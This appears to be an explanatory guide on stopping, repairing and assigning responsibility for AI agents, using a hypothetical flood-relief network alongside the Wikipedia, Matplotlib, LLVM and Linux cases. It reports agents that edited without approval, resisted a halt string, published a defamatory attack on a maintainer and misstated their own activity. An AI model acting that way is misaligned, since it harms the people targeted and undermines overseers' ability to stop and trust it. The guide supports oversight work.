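| Unanswered escalations: the share that nobody answered by their deadline | Too few people are on duty, messages are going to the wrong person, or false alarms are taking up their time | Call in reserves and test the contact list, then look for the trigger that causes most of the false alarms |
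| Successful appeals: the number that people won per 1,000 actions, counted separately for newcomers and each language | The agent is harming people in ways that reviewers miss | Repair the case, search for similar ones and add it to the planted tests; if nobody appeals, check that people know how to |

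## Stopping an agent and repairing its work

If an agent is doing harm, the project has to stop it before repairing anything. Otherwise the agent may undo the repairs, as Cyberbot II did when it kept deleting references that another bot had restored.

### The procedure in order

1. Suspend the agent's access. Disable its account and every key it uses, including those for outside services such as the one that sends its text messages.
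2. Stop its queued actions. A message that the agent scheduled an hour ago may still go out after its account stops working.
3. Recover its claimed tasks. End its leases immediately instead of waiting for them to expire.
4. List everything it changed since the fault began. Use the project's own log, and include messages it sent and private files it opened.
5. Repair the most harmful items first, starting with any that are still getting worse.
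6. Tell the people affected what went wrong, what the project has corrected and what they need to do.
7. Require approval before restart. Someone other than the operator should check the repair and rerun the saved test cases.

A volunteer can take the first three steps within minutes, without knowing the cause. Nobody should delete the agent's settings, because the operator will need them to find the fault.

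Suppose an update at 09:40 makes the flood-relief network's messaging agent tell everyone who asks for help that a crew is on its way. A volunteer notices at 11:10. By then about 125 people have received the false promise, and around six of them are in life-threatening danger. Those six may have stopped calling for help elsewhere, so two volunteers phone them first, which takes 15 minutes at five minutes a call. A coordinator texts a correction to the other 119. Phoning all 125 in the order their requests arrived would have taken the two volunteers more than five hours.

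The volunteers also have to look for decisions that people made because of the false messages, such as closing a request that seemed to have a crew. Reversing all the agent's changes at once is quick, but it can wipe out corrections people have made since. Software can reverse the agent's changes to records that nobody else has edited and leave the rest to a person.

Listing the changes is harder when the agent belongs to an outsider. Help Net Security reports that the Wikimedia Foundation was concerned about how much effort it took to investigate the activity of OpenAI's agents and work out who was behind it. The foundation published a file of the edits it attributed to the agents (linked in Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). A list of edits omits the agents' millions of requests for data, which changed no pages. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia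 tools, flooded its systems*, OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with the foundation. This could help because an operator's logs may include actions that the project never traced.

### Who should be able to stop an agent

In the flood-relief network, any volunteer on shift should be able to pause an agent, but only a coordinator should be able to restart it. Pausing the messaging agent by mistake for ten minutes delays about 14 confirmations, which is less harmful than letting a real fault run ten minutes longer. The operator should also be able to stop the agent at any time, but not restart it alone.

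Pausing the sorting agent is riskier. About 14 requests arrive in ten minutes, and there is roughly a 50% chance that at least one is life-threatening. The pause button should therefore also alert volunteers to start reading new requests themselves.

A volunteer could misuse the button, for instance by pausing the matching agent whenever it proposes sending their crew to an unpopular job. The software should record who pressed the button and ask for a one-line reason. A coordinator who isn't involved in the dispute should review the pause within 15 minutes. If the coordinator finds no fault with the agent, the same volunteer would need a coordinator's agreement to pause it again during the shift. The network shouldn't punish honest mistakes, because volunteers who fear a reprimand may wait for someone else to act.

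### TomWikiAssist

The case of TomWikiAssist, the agent that created Wikipedia articles without approval in March 2026, shows how much work can remain after a block. The Wikipedian reports that it ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act autonomously. It started editing on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March, and its new articles included "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight".

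Volunteer patrollers recognised machine-written text and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI. An editor posted a text string meant to halt the underlying model, and the agent stopped posting. According to IBTimes UK, an administrator, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for editing autonomously at scale without approval. Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated text came two weeks later, so it was not the reason.

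Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page, where other editors leave them messages. Less than a week later, the administrator used that page to ask what the agent was for. The agent answered at length and named its alleged operator. Another editor tried the text string again, but this time it failed.

The agent then posted a complaint against the editors. It accused one of incivility for calling it a "clanker", described the use of the string as harassment, and claimed that asking who ran it was an attack on a private person. The block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked uninvolved editors to file one. Administrators then removed its talk page access as well.

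After that, it posted on its own blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On the blog, it called the block fair but objected to the questioning. It also claimed to have been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK both date its first edits to less than a week before it was flagged. An agent's own account is therefore a poor basis for listing what it changed.

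The posts are also weak evidence that the agent decided to protest on its own. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, admitted he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. He considered the block an overreaction.

The Wikipedian judged that the agent caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. Editors could have avoided much of that drama by closing the talk page at the start and accepting an appeal only from the operator. But they had good reason to ask what the agent was doing and who ran it, and they would have learned less about both.

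### Asking an agent to stop and removing its access

A "please stop" message or a text string meant to halt the model works only if the agent's software responds to it, and the operator can change that software at any time. A block takes effect on the project's own systems, whatever the agent does.

Asking a project's own agent to stop can still be useful, because an agent that shuts down in an orderly way can finish a half-written record and release its tasks. If the fault is minor, the network could allow a minute for this and then remove the agent's access whether or not it has replied. If the agent is sending dangerous messages, a coordinator should remove its access before asking it to stop.

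Removing access has limits too. Wikipedia's block kept TomWikiAssist out of the encyclopedia but not off other sites, and only its operator could shut it down completely. An operator can also open another account. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which did not identify itself. It made machine-written edits to various articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Blocking its internet addresses would have been difficult and could have blocked innocent people. The account stopped editing, and administrators blocked it.

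Editors did not need to prove that HermeneuticMind was an agent before acting. One of them had argued in the wider debate about agents that Wikipedia should respond the same way to an agent and to a person pretending to be one.

The flood-relief network has to keep accepting requests from the resident's agent that copies pleas from social media, but it can put these requests in a separate queue, where a volunteer looks for urgent ones.

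### Presumptive removal of AI-generated text

After an account is blocked, someone has to deal with the text it leaves behind. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, which covers an earlier rule, quotes the argument that generating text quickly is a problem unless editors can delete it just as quickly.

The amount of repair work may be growing quickly. The Signpost (2025) reported on a graph in which edits by accounts blocked for using language models doubled about every 100 days. At that rate, the number would grow more than twelvefold in a year. But part of the rise may be due to editors catching more people, and the graph may include edits that those accounts made without AI.

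Wikipedia later adopted a guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, that lets editors remove a series of contributions without reviewing each one. It sets three requirements:

- Administrators have blocked the contributor for AI use, the contributor is inactive, or the contributor admits using AI and agrees to the clean-up. Editors can also agree in a public discussion that presumptive removal is appropriate.
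- If a block is in force, the contributor has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and nobody is currently appealing or discussing it.
- The contributions match, in timing and pattern, edits that editors have found very likely to be AI-generated.

Editors can then reverse the contributor's changes to existing articles. If the contributor is the only significant author of an article, an editor can nominate it for deletion. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the nomination meets the requirements and deletes the article.

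Anyone can restore removed text, but they must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it. They can also ask for a deleted article to be restored on the same terms. The person who removes text should link to the discussion that justifies the removal and invite others to restore what is worth keeping.

Suppose a blocked account made 400 edits, of which 40 were good. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. Removing them all at half a minute each would take a little over three hours, and if someone then restored the 40 good ones at 20 minutes each, the total would be less than 17 hours.

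By this measure, removal would save time unless nearly three quarters of the edits were good. Few people would accept a rule that removed so much good work, so time saved can't be the only test. Many good edits would probably never be restored, because nobody would have the time or interest to check them. Readers would lose that text, and honest contributors might leave.

Some accusations may be wrong. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were wrongly accused of adding AI-generated text to an article they had mostly written. They say their complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and the Wikimedia Foundation had so far failed. This is one person's account of a continuing dispute, and it doesn't show that anyone used presumptive removal against them.

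The guideline's weakest point is how it treats inactive contributors. It counts someone as inactive if they have made five or fewer edits to articles in the past 30 days, so a volunteer who spends a month in hospital would count. The other requirements give that volunteer some protection, but the volunteer could miss both the discussion and the five-day limit. Wikipedia could reduce this risk by emailing inactive contributors and waiting a month before deleting articles with no obvious errors.

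Even so, the rule probably makes sense for Wikipedia, because people can restore the text and don't have to spend weeks checking work that nobody takes responsibility for. A relief network should not apply it to requests for help. Even if 90 of an agent's 100 submissions were false, deleting all 100 could leave ten families without help, and restoring their requests the next day might be too late.

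### What happened when ClueBot NG stopped working

Stopping an agent also stops its useful work. In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG, Wikipedia's vandalism-removal bot, went down four times, for days or weeks each. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) uses these outages as natural experiments to study how the rest of Wikipedia's quality control coped.

Without the bot, bad edits took almost twice as long to revert. A significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at first, but the missed damage was eventually repaired. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that people had taken over the bot's work but did it much more slowly.

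HackerNoon's *The Role of Bots in Enhancing Wikipedia's Cooperation and Stability* attributes the recovery to the variety of Wikipedia's checkers, which included other bots, people using special tools and people using ordinary web browsers. But reframetech notes that removing vandalism without the bot takes considerable time that volunteers would rather spend writing articles.

The researchers didn't choose when the bot failed, so other things may have changed at the same time, although this is less likely to explain a pattern across four outages. Wikipedia's volunteers had also stayed in practice, because ClueBot NG caught only part of the vandalism and people kept removing the rest. If the flood-relief network's agents sort every request for a year, few volunteers may remember how to do it. Delays in repair also matter much more when someone's oxygen is running out than when an encyclopedia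 article has been vandalized.

### An hour without agents

The network can run a one-hour drill without the agents to find out whether its volunteers would cope. About 83 requests arrive in an average hour. Two volunteers can keep up, with an average wait of about a minute, if they spend a minute on each request and decide only whether it might be urgent. Three more can assess the flagged requests, of which there will be about 12 if the volunteers flag as many as the sorting agent does at its stricter threshold. The drill needs these five volunteers, a coordinator and an observer.

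| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:45 | The coordinator checks that no surge is under way and prints the open requests and the crew leaders' phone numbers |
| 10:00 | The coordinator suspends the matching and messaging agents, and hides the sorting agent's results from everyone except the observer |
| 10:00–11:00 | Two volunteers read new requests and flag any that might be urgent. Three others assess those and phone crews |
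| 11:00 | The coordinator restores the agents one at a time, and checks that they don't assign or message people whose requests volunteers have already handled |
| After 11:00 | The observer records how long the backlog takes to clear |

The observer protects real callers. If the sorting agent marks a request as life-threatening and no volunteer has flagged it within five minutes, the observer reads it and hands it over if the danger seems real. If this happens twice, or if more than ten requests are waiting for a first look, the coordinator ends the drill early.

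Only about four life-threatening requests will arrive in the hour, too few to measure how many the volunteers miss. The coordinator can add ten invented ones. The observer can remove each as soon as a volunteer flags it, so it doesn't take up assessment time. If volunteers find all ten, they could still be missing up to a quarter of life-threatening requests. If they find all 40 over four drills, the upper limit falls to about 7%.

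The observer should also time how long urgent callers wait for a crew to accept their request. If the wait is usually six minutes, a slowdown like Wikipedia's would raise it to about 12, and the network would probably want more people on call.

About 71 less urgent requests will still be waiting at the end. Once the agents are back, they can sort and match these requests, but people would need nearly 12 hours of work to assess them at ten minutes each. In a day-long outage, volunteers would have to postpone most routine requests or find many more helpers, so the network should decide in advance which requests can wait.

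A drill at 10 a.m. is a poor guide to what would happen at 3 a.m., so the network should repeat it at different hours and with newer volunteers. A drill also can't fully imitate a failure of the AI company's service, because the observer would then have no agent results to compare with. Volunteers can practise for such a failure by sorting an hour's worth of old requests, with the personal details changed and every agent switched off.

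## Establishing who answers for an agent

After a project has stopped an agent and begun repairs, people will ask who was responsible. They may be asking any of four things:

1. Who caused the harm?
2. Who must repair it?
3. Whom can the project sanction?
4. Who is legally liable?

The person who caused a harm may not be the one who has to respond to it or pay for it. If an update makes the messaging agent tell callers that boats are coming when they aren't, the agent's operator may have caused the harm, but the volunteers on shift have to phone the callers before anyone has worked that out. The network can take away the operator's access whether or not a court would make the operator pay. A rule that "the operator is responsible" may bind people who joined the project, but it doesn't stop an injured caller from suing the network.

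| | Caused the harm? | Must repair it? | Can the project sanction them? | Legally liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Often, through the agent's instructions, its access or a lack of supervision | Yes, if the project's rules require it, as Wikipedia's bot policy does | Yes, if the project knows who they are; otherwise it can only block the account | Possibly, but someone has to identify them first |
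| Volunteer who approved the action | Partly, if a reasonable check would have caught the mistake | They can help, but should not have to do it alone | Yes, though this is fair only if they had time to check and could refuse | Possibly, though some laws protect volunteers |
| Project | Partly, if it gave the agent too much access or had too few reviewers | Yes, towards the people it serves, whoever was at fault | Its members can replace coordinators or change the rules | Possibly, especially if it is a registered organisation |
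| Model's developer | Partly, if the model behaves badly under ordinary instructions | It can fix the model, but seldom the project's records | No, but the project can stop using the model | Possibly, but this may be hard to prove |

The agent is not in the table because it has no money to pay compensation and no legal standing, and punishing it would deter nobody.

### The Matplotlib case

These questions became hard to answer in February 2026, when an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who had closed its pull request to the charting library Matplotlib. Shambaugh described the case in four posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and the AI Incident Database has a copy of the first. Matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainers had been receiving a surge of poor contributions made with coding agents, so they required a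 person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it.

The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the same program that ran TomWikiAssist. Its log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), describes the change it proposed to three files. The change replaced one way of combining columns of numbers with a faster one, which cut the time for that step from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or by 36%.

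Shambaugh closed the request because the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and the task was "intended for human contributors". In his second post, he explained that he had found the possible improvement himself. Writing up the task and measuring the gain had taken him longer than making the change would have, but he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having. They would not have merged a human newcomer's version either, and the newcomer could reasonably have been annoyed, but would at least have learned something from the maintainers' feedback.

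The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent accused him of prejudice, ego and insecurity, and complained that the project had accepted his 25% improvement but rejected the agent's 36% one. Shambaugh says the post also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request. Its log included "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons the agent had learned.

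About a day later, the agent published an apology. According to Mossdorf, in *WTF*, it admitted it had gone too far and promised to read projects' guidelines more carefully and to discuss the work instead of the people. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting changes to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

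Ars Technica, a technology news site, then added a second false record by publishing quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. The AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh* records that the site retracted the article and apologised, and that one of the article's writers reportedly said he had mistaken an AI paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. In his third post, on his website The Shamblog, Shambaugh called this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had to correct itself. The agent's operator was still unknown, so nobody could put the same pressure on them.

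### What is known about human direction

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog reproduces the operator's account, which describes the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

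The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, and said they gave it very little day-to-day guidance. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it only that it "should act more professional".

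Read literally, one sentence of the statement means that the operator told the agent what to say. The rest of the statement suggests that a "not" is missing, but the error is awkward because the statement is the main evidence for the operator's innocence.

The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when right, but also not to "be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator said they didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. So either a person or the agent may have written the most combative instructions.

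Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The best evidence that the agent usually worked alone is its public activity on GitHub, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack about eight hours in. Nobody could have steered it throughout, but an operator needs only a minute to type an instruction, and private messages would not appear on GitHub. The operator, who is anonymous, also had good reason to play down their part, and nobody can check their account.

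The missing facts matter more for deciding how much to blame the operator, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one, than for deciding whether the operator helped cause it. Even by the operator's own account, they gave the agent a blog, told it to answer critics without asking, and left it running for days after the attack. The models' developers may also share some responsibility, because the personality file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. But outsiders don't know which model wrote the post, so they can't tell which company that would be.

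The agent itself defended the operator in a comment on GitHub, arguing that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent except add a line to its instructions. That is wrong, because an operator can also read posts before they go out, withhold access to the blog or switch the agent off.

Matplotlib could close the pull request and block the account, but it had no control over the agent's blog. The operator could have repaired some of the harm by deleting the post. Instead, Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive. Projects can't count on finding an agent's operator, although TomWikiAssist did name an alleged one.

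Legal liability is the least certain. Shambaugh called the attack defamatory in his posts, but he told Weiss (2026) in a March interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he didn't think it was libellous, because the untrue parts did not seriously damage his reputation. Anyone who wanted to sue would have to subpoena GitHub for the operator's email address, then use another subpoena to trace the address to a person.

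In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case like Matplotlib's, in which an agent being tested had pressured a real maintainer.

### Rules that make a person answer for each contribution

Some software projects, including LLVM and the Linux kernel, accept work only from a person who agrees to answer for it, so they don't have to search for an agent's operator.

LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the policy to a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025. Under the policy, the contributor is the author, whatever tools they used. They must read everything a model produced before asking anyone else to read it, and they must be able to answer questions about it.

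The Linux kernel's rule for AI agents builds on an older procedure, in which each patch, or proposed change, carries a "Signed-off-by" line. With this line, the sender certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who signs must have reviewed all the AI-generated code and takes full responsibility for it.

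| | LLVM | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The contributor, as author | The person who signs off the patch |
| What they must do | Read all of it, and be able to explain it in review | Review all the code and confirm that its licence is compatible |
| May an agent submit by itself? | No, and it may not post comments by itself either | No, an assistant "must never send anything itself" |
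| Must contributors disclose AI use? | Yes, if a substantial part came from a tool | The guide no longer has a section requiring this |
| What happens to poor work | Maintainers can ask for a justification, label it "extractive" and have moderators lock the discussion | Maintainers may ignore bug reports that come without a demonstration of the bug |

LLVM has one exception, a bot that uses language models to maintain some of its build files. The project's council approved it for a defined task, much as Wikipedia approves its bots.

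The kernel's disclosure rule changed several times in 2026. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the guide containing the rule to a maintainers' meeting in 2025. Under the guide for Linux 7.0, contributors were asked to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. In July, Corbet (2026) proposed shortening these details to "LLM" in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, arguing that the names were free advertising and gave reviewers little information. He also noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before accepting patches. *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, proposed the same month, would have deleted the whole section. A copy of the guide from September still had the shorter line, but the kernel's documentation site has since carried a version without the section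 and with no explanation of its removal.

The kernel project can drop disclosure without weakening the duty to answer for the code, because contributors still sign their patches. But if one version of a model turned out to make the same security mistake repeatedly, maintainers could no longer search for its name to find and recheck the patches made with it.

Both rules mostly settle who must fix a contribution and whom the project can sanction. They don't establish who caused a particular bug, and a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the code. They also depend on people being honest about who they are. Matplotlib had a similar rule, which gave Shambaugh a clear reason to close the request but didn't help identify the operator.

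### When the named person could not have checked

A named reviewer may become a scapegoat. The matching agent makes about 83 proposals an hour, and a proper check takes two minutes, so checking them all would keep nearly three coordinators busy. A coordinator alone on shift can check 30 an hour. If she accepts all 83 to keep crews moving, at least 53 go out without a proper check, all under her name. When a crew then drives to the wrong village, the log will show that she approved the trip, but not who left her to work alone.

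This objection is weaker for LLVM and the kernel, because they hold the contributor responsible. A contributor chooses to use the tool, can take a month to read the result, and can decide not to send it. A reviewer has no control over how much the agent produces.

A good reply is that responsibility must come with the time to check and the power to refuse. LLVM gives its maintainers this power by letting them answer a doubtful contribution with a standard paragraph asking the contributor to explain why it is worth reviewing. The coordinator needs a similar power, such as being able to slow the agent down, return proposals unread or mark them "not checked". If the network still wants to send out unchecked proposals, the coordinator in charge of all the districts should authorise that and be named in the record.

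A volunteer may have the power on paper to refuse an agent's proposal but feel unable to use it. Refusing to send a boat may leave someone on a roof, a far greater harm than refusing a pull request would do. Her power means very little unless the network gives her a backup she can call. There are also mistakes that no reviewer could see. If the list of closed roads was wrong, she could have spent ten minutes on the proposal and still approved it. She should answer for doing the check properly, whatever the result.

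Reviewers can also use lack of time as an excuse. The network's log can help test this because it shows how many proposals a reviewer had. If she received ten in an hour and approved them all within a minute, her workload doesn't explain the rush. Anonymous approvals would remove the risk of a scapegoat, but they would also bring back the diffusion of responsibility that naming someone is meant to prevent.

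### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it into use under their own name, from deployers, who use one under their authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. The flood-relief network would be a deployer if it operated in the EU, and probably also the provider of any agent it had built, even though it charges nothing. The resident whose agent copies pleas from social media might be neither a provider nor a deployer.

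The Act's main transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider must make sure people who interact directly with an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious. The messaging agent's texts should therefore say that software sent them. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A flood bulletin would probably be exempt if a coordinator has properly checked it and the network publishes it as its own.

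The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, which include those that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out emergency services. The sorting agent does much the same, although it is unclear whether a volunteer network counts as an emergency service. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system.

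If the sorting agent counts as high-risk, the power to refuse would be a legal requirement from that date, as well as a matter of fairness. A network that put an untrained volunteer in charge of the agent with no power to overrule it would probably be breaking the law.

The US federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects unpaid volunteers for nonprofit organisations and government bodies from personal liability for ordinary carelessness while acting in their role. It does not cover gross negligence, recklessness, crime or flagrant indifference to someone's safety. It also excludes harm a volunteer causes while driving a vehicle or boat for which the state requires a licence or insurance, and such driving is much of what relief crews do.

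Congress passed the Act long before AI agents, so applying it to them takes some guesswork. A coordinator who read a proposal carefully and made an honest mistake would have a strong claim to protection. If she had approved 200 proposals without opening any, an injured person could argue that she was grossly negligent. An operator who volunteers for the network might also be protected, but a stranger who sends an agent to its web form would not.

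The Act does not protect the organisation itself, so an injured person can still sue the network. Before using agents, the network should ask its insurer whether the policy covers decisions volunteers make with the agents' help.

### Who answers for one missed request

Suppose Idris Bell also looks after the sorting agent at night. At 22:00, tired of false alarms about flooded cellars, he tells it to treat water in cellars and stairwells as routine. The network requires operators to rerun the saved test cases after a change like this, but he doesn't, and the software lets the change go live anyway.

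At 01:20, a man writes that there is water on the stairs and his mother can't walk. The agent ranks the request as routine. Joan Ellery, the only volunteer reading low-ranked requests, has an hour to get through 240 of them. She has 15 seconds for each one, although a first look should take a minute. She leaves the man's request in the ordinary queue. A volunteer on the morning shift finds it at 07:30, and a crew takes his mother to hospital with hypothermia.

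| | Share in causing it | Repair | Sanction by the network | Legal position in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idris Bell, operator | The largest, because he skipped the test | Restores the old instructions and lists every request ranked since 22:00 | May no longer change an agent without a second person | Probably protected if he is an unpaid volunteer, unless a court finds gross negligence |
| Joan Ellery, reviewer | Very small, because she had a quarter of the time she needed | None required | None | Probably protected |
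| The network | Large, because it scheduled one reader and let an untested change go live | Has people reread the listed requests, and contacts the family | Its members review the night rota and have the software block untested changes | The likeliest to face a claim |
| Model's developer | Little or none, because the agent followed Bell's instruction | None, unless the tests reveal a fault in the model | None, though the network could change supplier | A claim would probably fail |

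At the average rate, the agent has ranked about 790 requests since 22:00. Eight volunteers can take a first look at all of them in about an hour and 40 minutes, and they should start before anyone discusses Bell's access.

Different facts would change the table. If Ellery had needed to read only 20 requests in that hour, she would share more of the blame. If Bell had changed nothing and the supplier had altered the model overnight without telling anyone, Bell would have done nothing wrong. The network should then take the matter up with the supplier.

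Helen Osei, the coordinator who drew up the night rota, phones the family that morning. She explains what went wrong, says the network had too few people reading requests, and gives them the name of someone outside the rota who will handle any complaint.
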